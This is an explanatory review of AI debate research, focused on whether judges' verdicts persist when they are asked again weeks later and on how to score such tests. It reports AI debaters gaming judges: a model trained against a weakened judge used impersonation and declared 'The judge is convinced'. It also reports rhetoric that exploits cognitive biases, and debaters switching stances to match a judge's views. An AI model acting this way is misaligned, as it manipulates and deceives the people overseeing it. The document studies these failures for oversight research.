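# Delayed re-judging of AI debates: does the persuasion fade or last?

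## What is delayed re-judging, and why ask a debate judge twice?

Delayed re-judging tests the verdicts that judges reach in AI debates. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides between them. Delayed re-judging puts the same question to the same judge again after days, weeks or months, with no second debate in between. If the judge has changed sides, the first verdict may have rested on little more than a debater's eloquence. If the judge gives the same answer, the debate may have given them sounder reasons for it, though people also stick to answers out of habit or pride.

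The test matters most for questions of value and policy, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. These questions have no answer key, so an experimenter cannot check whether the judge picked the right side.

### How an AI debate works

People train AI systems partly by grading their answers, which works badly once the systems know more than the graders. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a response to this problem. In a debate, a rival system wins by pointing out flaws in an answer, and the grader might recognise a flaw they could not have found alone.

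Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate the debate game with a choice of holiday. One AI system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska side has nothing to add, Bali wins, and the traveller has learned something a bare recommendation would have left out. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to attack the other's weak points. The scheme rests on the hypothesis that when both sides play as well as possible, the argument that most convinces the judge is also true and useful, because a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

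Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. The judge can typically question the consultant, and the experimenters have the consultant defend the wrong answer about half the time. Consultancy represents the ordinary case where a person grades a single system's answer without a critic's help.

A verdict can be used to train the AI debaters as well as to settle the question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people say which of a model's answers they prefer, and training pushes the model towards answers of that kind. A debate verdict can replace that preference, and training then strengthens whatever the winner did. Models may learn to bring sound evidence or to adopt a confident tone, depending on which the judges reward. Researchers call the second outcome judge hacking, and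 it already happens with AI judges. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade a deliberately weakened AI judge. With no opponent to contradict it, the model began to use impersonation and to comment on its own success, with lines such as "The judge is convinced". Adding an opponent's reply and one further rebuttal helped, bringing the weakened judge close to the accuracy that a standard judge reached with the reply alone.

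Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it. A careful judge would reason better than they could alone, while a biased judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would become more biased. They said they did not know which description fits most people.

### Questions without an answer key

Irving and Askell also point out that debate is most useful where no other source of truth exists, since anyone who had one could train a model on it directly, but that without one, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer. They get around this by starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, and working up to questions of value.

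Most experiments since then have stayed in domains where the answer can be verified. For instance, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than consultancy or the answer alone. In such domains, accuracy figures can show when judges have been charmed rather than convinced. Without an answer key, a charmed judge looks just like a convinced one, because both picked a side, may feel sure of it, and can repeat the winner's reasons.

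Subjective questions also change the debaters' incentives. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), language models could choose which stance to defend on a set of subjective questions. They were much more likely to switch stance when the prompt described a judge whose views conflicted with their first choice. Telling the judge what they want to hear is less risky on a question of value than on a factual question, where the other side may produce the fact that disproves it.

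### What moves an immediate verdict

Detective stories have known answers, which makes them useful for studying the effect of presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who did it in four mysteries, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then regenerated one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four techniques: anchoring (exploiting the weight people give to whatever they hear first), added length, logical fallacies, or professional-sounding jargon. They left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The manipulated side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of the truth. This gave them 68 debates, including four without any manipulation.

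Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the real culprit. On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, since only a fraction of the judges saw each technique. The experiment therefore supports the claim that manipulative presentation in general sways judges, but it can't show which techniques are responsible.

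The size of the effect needs careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues selected debates for their power to sway, keeping a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They also told the models which techniques to use, so the result doesn't show whether models would find the same techniques during training. On the other hand, the judges in the experiment had advantages that a judge of policy lacks: a closed set of facts, a definite answer and money for finding it. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulating side, and those who did chose that side less often than the others (48% against 63%).

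Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may simply have been easier.

Judges whose written explanations relied on physical evidence identified the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A debate about a question of value, such as road charges, also involves checkable facts, but no fact settles how much a shorter commute for one person is worth against a day's wages for another.

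### Evidence that debate helps

None of this shows that judges would do better without debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, showed them a short AI debate, and asked again. Roughly half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, with no real change under consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. The gap of about nine points between the two groups' final accuracy is therefore a more cautious estimate of the benefit than the sixteen-point rise. Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate.

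Carro and colleagues also ran a version that is similar in spirit to a delayed test. Some judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. For example, a judge who believed that supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s, and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges should do better on the new question if they revised the underlying belief, but not if they only picked up the winning side's argument. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because judges in both versions finished at nearly the same accuracy. But the confidence interval on that difference runs from 15 points worse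 to 13 points better, which is too wide to tell whether it does.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on subjects where people already hold firm opinions. Its participants, 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, assessed factual claims about the disease in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

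Harmful reversals, in which a judge began with the right answer and ended with the wrong one, made up 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions among mainstream judges. Among sceptics, the two procedures did not differ significantly. Unopposed consultants often changed judges' minds, whether they argued for the right answer or the wrong one. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had the right one, only about half the judges kept their answer. When the consultant was right and the judge wrong, three-quarters of the judges switched to the right answer. Hearing from an opposing debater seems to make at least some judges less likely to abandon a right answer.

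Debate does not always help judges, even on factual questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people debated hard reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, with no significant gain in the judges' accuracy. Together, the experiments suggest that an immediate verdict depends on both the evidence and how the debaters present it, and that the influence of each varies with the setting. Researchers can estimate how much each matters when the questions have an answer key, but they need another method for policy questions, which have none.

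### Asking again

Delayed re-judging means asking a debate judge for a verdict again after some time has passed, because the effect of eloquent phrasing may wear off sooner than the effect of a good reason.

Suppose two AI systems debate the road charge. One argues that it will clear the streets for buses and pay for more of them. The other replies that it will fall hardest on night-shift workers, who have no bus to take. The judge, a resident with no strong view, votes for the charge. A month later, a researcher writes to ask the judge only the original question, and the judge says no. The first speaker's polish may have won the vote, and its effect may have since faded. The judge may have kept thinking about the night-shift workers. Or the judge may have wavered anyway, as people do on matters where they hold no firm view, so scoring such a test requires a comparison group that saw no debate.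 A second yes would also be ambiguous. The judge may have weighed the reasons and still find them good, or may have told friends about the vote and become reluctant to change it.

Early writing on debate already gave considered answers more authority than quick ones. Irving and Askell define human values, roughly, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with allowance for differences between groups. They expect direct answers to come mostly from fast, intuitive judgement, and they want slower deliberation to count too. At the limit, they imagine a person who has all the world's knowledge, has learned to avoid their own biases and can think for as long as they like. One could then define an aligned AI system by that person's answer. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy, and doubt whether the concept is well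 defined for real people.

A month's wait falls far short of that ideal. It gives the judge time but no new knowledge and no warning about biases, and the judge may spend none of that time thinking about road charges. It can still catch verdicts that the judge no longer holds later. Irving and Askell suggest telling good judges from bad ones by comparing their verdicts with those of people who had more time to think. Delayed re-judging similarly compares one person's earlier and later verdicts.

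### The missing experiment

Liu and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all collected their judges' verdicts in the same session as the debate. Liu and colleagues planned for sessions of about fifteen minutes, and Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged eleven. No other study appears to have waited longer. Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web in December 2026 found no AI debate experiment that asked its judges the same question again days or weeks later.

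The experiment that comes closest to delayed re-judging is by Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*. They had 527 Americans argue about political issues, most of them with an AI chatbot, and invited them back 14 days later. But the participants argued rather than judged, and the second session covered a new topic, so it could not show whether their views on the first topic had lasted. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), participants were asked follow-up questions two to six weeks later, but they too had debated or written rather than judged.

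There are firmer numbers for one-sided conversations with AI, which resemble consultancy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that 14% remained after five to ten months. Whether a debate verdict would fade at a similar rate is unknown. A debate judge has also heard the rebuttal, which might make the verdict last longer or fade sooner. Most of the evidence on how long debate verdicts last is therefore indirect and comes from research on other kinds of persuasion.

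## How is a delayed re-judging test run and scored?

Research on persuasion and moral judgement already provides most of what a delayed re-judging test would need. The basic design collects three verdicts from each judge and compares the judges with a group who saw no debate. The test is fairly simple to run but harder to score, because a debate's influence can fade even when most judges keep their verdicts, or last even when many change them.

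### Three verdicts and a control group

To test the road-charge debate, a researcher might recruit several hundred residents and first ask each one whether the city should bring in the charge. Asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 also helps, since a judge's confidence can fall from 90 to 55 while the answer stays yes.

A random draw then splits the residents into two groups. The debate group watches the debate, and each judge gives an immediate verdict. The control group spends about as long on something unrelated and then answers the same question. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which tested whether an AI system could talk people out of conspiracy theories about two recent shootings. Some participants discussed the conspiracy theory with the AI, while others discussed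 whether cats or dogs make better companions.

After four weeks, the researcher puts the original question to both groups again, without reminding anyone of their earlier answer.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference between their immediate verdicts, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the debate. The control group's later answers show how opinion would have drifted without the debate. The researcher can use the opening verdict to identify judges who changed sides, and adjusting for it makes the estimates more precise. But judges who have just committed to an answer may be slower to change it. The researcher can check for this by skipping the opening question for a random half of each group.

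Unlike one-sided persuasion, a debate in which both sides argue well may push as many judges towards the charge as away from it. The average effect will then be close to zero even if a third of the judges switched. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing one side to receive an advantage and measuring movement towards that side. Liu and colleagues did this with manipulative rhetoric in their detective stories, and a delayed verdict would show whether the advantage outlasts the memory of the speeches. Adding a consultancy group would show whether hearing an opponent changes how long verdicts last.

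To compare several intervals, it is safer to re-ask a separate group of judges at one, four and twelve weeks than to re-ask the same judges every time, because answering again gives people another chance to rehearse their answer.

### The retention ratio

The usual score is the retention ratio, which is the persuasive effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect. Each effect is a difference between the debate group and the control group:

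retention ratio = (debate group − control group, at follow-up) ÷ (debate group − control group, immediately)

A ratio of 1 means the whole effect lasted through the wait, and 0 means none of it did. A ratio above 1 means the effect grew, and a negative ratio means it reversed.

Imagine that half of each group supports the road charge at the outset, and that the test then produces these figures:

| | Debate group | Control group | Difference |
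|---|---|---|---|
| Support the charge immediately | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Support the charge after four weeks | 55% | 51% | 4 points |
| Dropped the charge during the wait | 13.5% | 6.5% | 7 points |
| Took up the charge during the wait | 6.5% | 7.5% | −1 point |
| Changed verdict in either direction | 20% | 14% | 6 points |

The debate raised support by 12 points at first, but a month later the increase had shrunk to 4 points. The retention ratio is therefore one third, which means that most of the debate's influence on the group has gone.

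The individual judges were steadier than that figure suggests. Four in five gave the same verdict both times. Among those who changed, some dropped the charge and others adopted it, so their changes partly cancelled out. In the control group, 14% also changed their answer, although nobody had tried to persuade them. The rate among debate judges was only 6 percentage points higher.

Whether the group effect lasts is therefore a separate question from how many judges change their verdicts. If 10% of the debate judges had stopped supporting the charge and another 10% had started, support would have stayed at 62% and the effect would have remained almost intact, with the same 20% of judges changing their verdict. If 11% had stopped supporting it and nobody had started, support would have fallen to 51%, the same as in the control group. The effect would have disappeared, even though fewer judges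 changed than among the controls. The group effect matters to someone who trains AI debaters on the average verdict of many judges, while someone who relies on a single judge's decision needs to know how likely that judge is to decide differently next month.

Of the judges who backed the charge after the debate, 78% still do, compared with 87% of the control participants who backed it. Without the control group, a reader could not tell whether 78% was high or low.

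### When the ratio becomes unreliable

When the immediate effect is small, an error in measuring it can greatly distort the retention ratio. Suppose the true immediate effect of the road-charge debate is 12 points, but an unlucky sample of judges gives an estimate of 6. A follow-up effect of 4 points would then give a retention ratio of two thirds instead of one third, even though the persuasion lasted no longer.

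Reducing the problem takes very large samples. With 200 judges in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio in the worked example runs from about −1.6 to 1.0, which covers everything from a reversal bigger than the original effect to full retention. With 2,000 in each group, the interval still runs from about 0.1 to 0.5.

Debates between well-matched opponents will probably have small immediate effects, which make the ratio of delayed to immediate effect unreliable. Liu and colleagues' estimate of 8.6 points was so imprecise that if a later study found 4 points remaining, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4, even before allowing for error in the 4. It is better to report both effects and the change between them, with intervals for both effects, and give the ratio only where the immediate effect is large and precise.

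### The persistence coefficient

Costello and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their AI conversations lowered belief in the conspiracy theories by roughly 7 points on a 100-point scale, and they worried that their follow-up a month after the second shooting had too few participants to detect whatever remained. They therefore planned two analyses. One was the ordinary comparison between groups. The other was a regression that Lin and colleagues had used in earlier work on persuading voters, and it relates each person's later change to their immediate change:

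t₂ − t₀ = b₁(t₁ − t₀) + b₂t₀ + error

Here t₀ is a person's belief before the conversation, t₁ is their belief just after it, and t₂ is their belief at follow-up. The persistence coefficient, b₁, is the share of an immediate change that remains at follow-up. If two people start with the same belief and one moves 10 points further than the other during the conversation, a b₁ of 0.3 means the gap between them at follow-up will be 3 points on average. The b₂ term accounts for the fact that people with extreme starting beliefs tend to drift back towards the middle.

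The method gains precision by using differences between individuals as well as between groups. In the study of the shootings, b₁ was 0.12 for beliefs about a later attack and 0.19 for general conspiracy beliefs. These figures cannot be compared with the retention ratio of a debate verdict, because the follow-up measured beliefs other than those people had discussed with the AI.

The coefficient b₁ describes how long changes of belief tend to last, whatever caused them. Costello and colleagues say it is not a treatment effect. The formula does not include random assignment. It pools all participants, including the control group, and counts a change in the same way whether the AI persuaded the person or the person simply answered differently the second time. For general conspiracy beliefs, the coefficient was almost identical in the two groups (0.19 and 0.20), although the control group's figure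 was imprecise.

This can make persuasion seem to last when there was none. Suppose a judge misreads the opening question about road charges but reads it correctly both later times. The judge's answer changes during the debate and stays changed a month later, which raises b₁ even though the debate had no effect. Anything else that affects both later answers but not the first has the same result. Costello and colleagues consider such influences unlikely in their study because only minutes separated the first two measurements, but they still call the result only suggestive. Their caution seems right, given how often people change their answers for no apparent reason.

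### How often people change their answers unprompted

In the worked example, 14% of control participants changed their verdict, which is a realistic figure. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save others, and participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first set predicted the second perfectly.

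Between the two sessions, 49% of ratings shifted, by about two points on average. Of all ratings, 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. The rate of crossing ranged from 8% in the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient for their organs to 20% in the one about diverting poisonous gas towards a single worker. Counting every shift gives more than three times as much instability as counting only changes of side, so researchers should decide what counts as a change before anyone looks at the data.

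When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked a third time, a week later, most of the changes did not last. People who had switched sides on a dilemma had about five times the odds of switching again. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. These reports are weak evidence on their own, because people do not always know why they changed an answer, but the repeated switching suggests that much of the change was wavering. A delayed re-judging test could check for wavering by asking some judges for a fourth verdict a week after the delayed one.

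Spontaneous change also depends heavily on the question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. On cases where almost everyone agreed, the figure in their second study was 1% or less. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people and found rates between 6% and 20%. Answers were less stable when the choice involved more trade-offs. A researcher therefore can't use a rate of spontaneous change from another study, and the control group has to answer the same question as the judges.

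These kidney figures understate how often two answers would differ. A person who randomly departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time, because either answer could be the unusual one. Delayed re-judging compares pairs of answers, so the higher figure applies.

Simple agreement can also mislead when opinion is lopsided. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that if one of two labels makes up 95% of the answers, two raters who ignored the question would still agree about 90% of the time. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. The correction makes little difference to the road-charge example, where opinion is almost evenly split, but it would matter for a proposal that nearly everyone supports.

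### Re-running an AI judge

AI judges also contradict themselves. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses to each of 29 tasks, and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the model's majority verdict. On about half the tasks the verdict was nearly always the same, while on the other half an average of 23.6% of runs differed from the majority. Some of these flips may come from a preference for whichever response came first, since Yagubyan shuffled the order between runs. The responses were also deliberately close in quality, which makes flips more likely.

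Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three openly available models three times each on several judging tasks. When the task was to compare two conversations, even the most consistent model gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Newer models have since surpassed all the judges in both studies, so verdicts may now change less often between runs.

Researchers can reduce this noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This cut Yagubyan's rates to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. They can also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. On average, 11 runs were enough to match the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time.

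Re-running an AI judge after a delay measures the noise in its verdicts, which is different from getting a delayed verdict from a person. A model that stays the same and keeps no memory between runs does not forget a speech or think it over, so waiting a month changes nothing. It judges the debate afresh if the researcher shows it the transcript again, and without the transcript the debate cannot influence it at all. Any test of an AI system that does keep a memory would need to subtract the noise first.

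### The comparison group changes the story

The choice of control group can make the same effect look short-lived or durable. Corbett and Tangen randomly assigned 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology to three equal groups. One group talked with an AI system that tried to correct the misconception, one read a textbook-style passage containing accurate information, and one had a neutral conversation with an AI system. Participants rated their belief in the misconception beforehand, immediately afterwards, after ten days and after two months.

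In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues reanalysed the data in October 2026. The table shows how much lower belief was, in points on a 0–100 scale, in the group that had the corrective conversation than in each other group, and the retention ratio calculated from those figures.

| Compared with | Immediately | After 10 days | After 2 months | Retention ratio at 2 months |
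|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI conversation | 36.6 | 29.6 | 20.8 | 0.57 |
| Textbook passage | 9.8 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 0.84 |

The corrective conversation's advantage over the neutral one shrank by 15.8 points in two months, but only 6.0 of those points came from belief in the misconceptions rebounding in the corrective group. The other 9.8 points, about 62% of the shrinkage, came from belief falling in the neutral group, which had received no correction.

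Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high readings to be followed by more ordinary ones. Corbett and Tangen targeted the misconception that each participant rated most strongly at the start, so some of those ratings were probably higher than the person would usually give.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues rightly warn against treating the 15.8 points as a loss of improvement in the corrective group's own beliefs. The figure is still a fair measure of how much less difference the conversation made after two months, because people who never had it had moved part of the way on their own. A debate experiment should therefore publish the level of support in each group each time it is measured, as well as the differences between groups, so that readers can see whether the judges went back to their old views or the controls caught up.

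In the comparison with the textbook passage, by contrast, belief rebounded by similar amounts in both groups (6.0 and 4.5 points), so the gap between them hardly changed. The ratio of 0.84 suggests strong retention, but the same calculation gives 1.32 at ten days. Neither ratio is very informative, because the immediate advantage of 9.8 points has a wide confidence interval (3.0 to 16.5).

The data also don't show that the advantage held steady. An exploratory test ruled out a change of more than 7.5 points in either direction but could not rule out a change of 5. A loss of 7.5 points would have removed three-quarters of the original advantage. A comparison between debate and consultancy would have the same problem. If both groups lost the same number of points, debate would keep all of its advantage over consultancy but lose much of its advantage over no debate.

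### Judges who do not come back

Some judges will not return for the delayed verdict. Keswani and colleagues asked people to take part in five sessions, and of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, only 132 completed all five. Such attrition wastes data and can bias the result if those who drop out differ from those who stay. For example, judges who found the debate gripping may be more likely to return, and the debate may also have persuaded them more.

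The easiest way to deal with dropout is to prevent it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong paid a bonus to people who completed all three waves, and 262 of the 288 they invited to the last wave took part. Some people will still drop out, and researchers have several ways of dealing with that.

The simplest safeguard is to calculate both halves of the retention ratio from the same people. In the first of Costello and colleagues' two experiments, the immediate effect was 9.1 points among people who later returned and 4.6 among those who did not. The gap may be due to chance, but dividing the returners' follow-up effect by everyone's immediate effect would tend to exaggerate retention. In Corbett and Tangen's data, the same mismatch would understate it. The immediate advantage over the textbook passage was 9.8 points among all participants and 8.7 among those who completed every stage. The completers'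 advantage after two months was 8.1 points, which gives a ratio of 0.94 using their own immediate advantage and 0.83 using that of all participants.

Weighting can make the returners resemble the original sample. The researcher estimates how likely each kind of participant was to return, and gives more weight to returners who were less likely to do so. A judge with a 50% chance of returning counts twice, standing in for a similar judge who didn't return. When Costello and colleagues did this, one of their follow-up effects fell from 3.3 points to 2.3 and was no longer statistically significant. The method corrects only for characteristics that the researcher measured. For a debate, these should include the immediate verdict, since it may influence who returns.

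Lee bounds show how far selective dropout could have distorted the result. Suppose each group in the road-charge test began with 200 people, and 180 debate judges returned but only 160 controls. The debate group then contains up to 20 people who might not have returned if they had been controls. Nobody knows which 20, so the researcher removes 20 supporters of the charge from the debate group and recalculates the effect, then repeats the calculation with 20 opponents removed instead. With 55% support among the 180 debate judges and 51% among the controls, the effect could lie anywhere from about −2 to 11 points. A modest difference in return rates can therefore leave even the direction of a 4-point effect uncertain. The method assumes that seeing the debate never makes anyone less likely to return, and the bounds do not account for sampling error.

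The researcher can also fill in the missing answers under a pessimistic assumption. Costello and colleagues recalculated their persistence coefficients as if everyone who failed to return had gone back completely to their original belief, and the coefficients barely changed. This is a demanding test of a claim that persuasion lasts, but a poor test of a claim that it fades, because it assumes fading among the missing judges. The researcher should test that second claim by assuming instead that the missing judges kept their immediate verdicts.

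Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested different assumptions about the missing answers, shifting them in one group at a time by up to 30 points in either direction. The shrinkage compared with the neutral conversation remained under every assumption, but how much of it came from the neutral group was less certain. If the people missing from that group held beliefs 30 points stronger than the model predicted, the group's share of the shrinkage fell from 62% to 39%. When the researchers kept the filled-in answers within the 0 to 100 scale, the share stayed above half.

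### Remembered answers and news

People may repeat an answer because they remember giving it, which makes their opinions look more stable than they are. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the names of the characters in their dilemmas between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions, shuffled the facts about them, and mixed the repeated cases in with dozens of others.

A judge who has watched a debate on road charges will probably recognise the question later, however well the researcher disguises it. The researcher can still place it within a longer survey and reverse the order of the answers. The survey can end by asking judges what verdict they gave last time, so that the researcher can compare those who remember with those who don't. Control participants may also remember their earlier answers, so comparing judges with them removes part of the problem, but a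 verdict given after a debate is likely to be more memorable than an ordinary survey answer.

Rewording the question is riskier, because new wording can change answers by itself. When Yagubyan gave the AI judges two versions of the same instructions, the majority verdict differed in 5 of 20 cases. If the researcher rewords the question, both groups should see the same new version.

News can also change minds during the wait. If the city publishes figures showing that traffic has got worse, support for the charge may rise whether or not people saw the debate. Re-asking both groups on the same days deals with this as long as the news affects them equally, since the change cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's result from the other's. But judges who heard about night-shift workers with no bus to take may pay more attention to a story about cuts to night buses. News can also hide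 an effect that still exists. If a scandal pushes support down to 5% in both groups, there is little room for a difference between them.

The follow-up survey should therefore ask judges what they have read or heard about the subject since the first session. Starting batches of judges on different dates also helps, because a single event will then fall within the waiting period of only some batches. A debate about an invented city would avoid local news, but judges with no stake in the outcome may hold their verdicts less firmly than residents who would have to pay the charge.

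## Why does persuasion fade, and what makes some of it last?

Most persuasion wears off. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) recounts that in laboratory studies of the 1960s and 1970s, changes of opinion usually faded within days or weeks. Some changes last for months, and psychologists have theories about which ones. These theories matter for delayed re-judging because a debate's effect on a judge's verdict can fade for several reasons, and only some of them suggest a problem with the debate.

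### Why opinions drift back

The simplest explanation for fading is forgetting. A resident who voted for the road charge because of a figure about bus times may have forgotten it a month later, and may see no other reason to support the charge.

Persuasion sometimes fades even though there was no argument to forget. A message can make one consideration come easily to mind, so that it counts for more than usual for a while, an effect psychologists call priming. A judge who has just heard ten minutes about buses will probably think of the charge in terms of buses. Moods can have a similar effect. Hill and colleagues cite a study in which college football wins on the weekend before an election raised the incumbent's vote share by about one percentage point, while earlier wins made no difference.

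As the emphasis or mood passes, older considerations return. The resident may have spent years thinking about the cost of driving to work, and one debate adds little to that. Friends, local news and the daily commute may then reinforce the old view. Surroundings can also preserve a new opinion. Hill and colleagues argue that short-lived effects become lasting when the messages behind them never stop, as with wartime propaganda. A judge who hears a single debate doesn't get that repetition.

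Even a long and well-made message can lose most of its effect. The University of Pennsylvania sent its incoming class Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a 464-page book about the American food system, and held a lecture and discussions about it. Hormes, Rozin and colleagues (2013) surveyed students there for *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last*. That autumn, the new students averaged 5.4 on a 0–10 scale of agreement with the book's outlook, compared with 4.3 among older students. A year later, the class that had received the book averaged 4.6, almost the same as everyone else.

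That class still differed on two beliefs: opposition to corn subsidies and the view that the quality of American food was declining. Both differences were small, and the researchers tested seven attitudes, so chance may explain them. The researchers also compared year groups instead of assigning the book at random. Hormes and colleagues suggest that readers forgot the book's content, lost the feelings it had stirred and went back to old eating habits, but the study can't separate these causes.

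### Judging while listening, or later from memory

People who expect to give an opinion tend to weigh each point as they hear it, adjusting an overall view that they store in memory. Psychologists call this online processing. The stored view can last after people forget the arguments that produced it. People who don't expect the question form an opinion when asked, based on whatever they can remember that day, which is called memory-based processing.

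Hill and colleagues describe an experiment by Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau that shows the difference. Participants read the policy positions of fictitious candidates. After a delay, they listed the positions they could remember and then rated the candidates. The ratings reflected all the positions, even the forgotten ones, so participants had apparently formed a view while reading. But when Mitchell repeated the procedure over several weeks, with one new position each week, the latest position dominated the ratings. Her participants kept a running view of the candidates but didn't use it when rating them.

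*Attitudes*, a review by Tormala and Rucker (2025), reports that most researchers think people can store attitudes and retrieve them later, though some argue that people construct an attitude afresh each time they need one. The review also notes that people often forget much of the information behind an attitude they still hold.

Debate judges know from the start that they will have to give a verdict, which should encourage them to weigh the arguments as they listen. Their verdicts may therefore last longer than impressions from advertisements, which viewers have no particular reason to evaluate. A judge may also still hold a verdict a month later without recalling the arguments that produced it. Mitchell's result suggests a risk that the judge will instead answer from whatever they read about road charges that week.

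### The elaboration likelihood model

The best-known theory of why some persuasion lasts is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. Elaboration is effortful thinking about the arguments in a message, including how they fit with what a person already knows. Persuasion that comes mainly from such thinking takes the central route. On the peripheral route, people rely on simple cues, such as an attractive speaker, an expert source or the sheer number of arguments. They depend more on cues when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the arguments.

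The model predicts that changes made by the central route will last longer, guide behaviour better and resist counterarguments better. Someone who thinks an argument through repeatedly connects the new points to their existing beliefs about the subject. This makes the new attitude easier to retrieve and gives them more material for defending it. They may also feel more confident in it because they know they thought about it. A cue creates a much weaker connection to those beliefs, though enough repetition can make its effect last too.

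Suppose one judge works out what the road charge would cost a neighbour on night shifts, while another notices only that one side made more points. Both vote against the charge right after the debate, but the model predicts that the second judge's verdict will fade sooner. The added length that Liu and colleagues tested in their detective stories may work as a cue of this kind. If so, its effect should shrink in a delayed verdict.

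Cárdaba, Briñol and colleagues (2013) tested the prediction in *The effect of Need for Cognition on the stability of prejudiced attitudes*. Need for cognition is the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, measured by questionnaire. They gave 76 Spanish students either a message with seven strong arguments in favour of South American immigrants or an unrelated message about swipe cards. The message about immigrants also cited prestigious sources, to persuade people who paid little attention to the arguments. It improved attitudes by about one point on a nine-point scale, whatever the student's need for cognition. Two days later, more of the change remained among students with a higher need for cognition.

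This is only modest support for the model, because the delay was just two days and the follow-up analysis included about 59 students. The researchers also didn't control how much anyone thought, and students who enjoy thinking may differ in other ways, such as how much they already know. A longer study by Chong and Druckman, which Hill and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern. Strong arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared after 21 days, except among the few participants with the highest need for cognition.

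Effortful thinking can be biased. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration from biased elaboration, in which a person mostly generates thoughts that favour one side. A judge who spends a month thinking up reasons to support their party's position is also elaborating, and the model gives no reason to expect that verdict to fade quickly.

### Two decay curves

Researchers describe fading with mathematical curves, which matter because they give different forecasts. The simplest is exponential decay at a constant rate:

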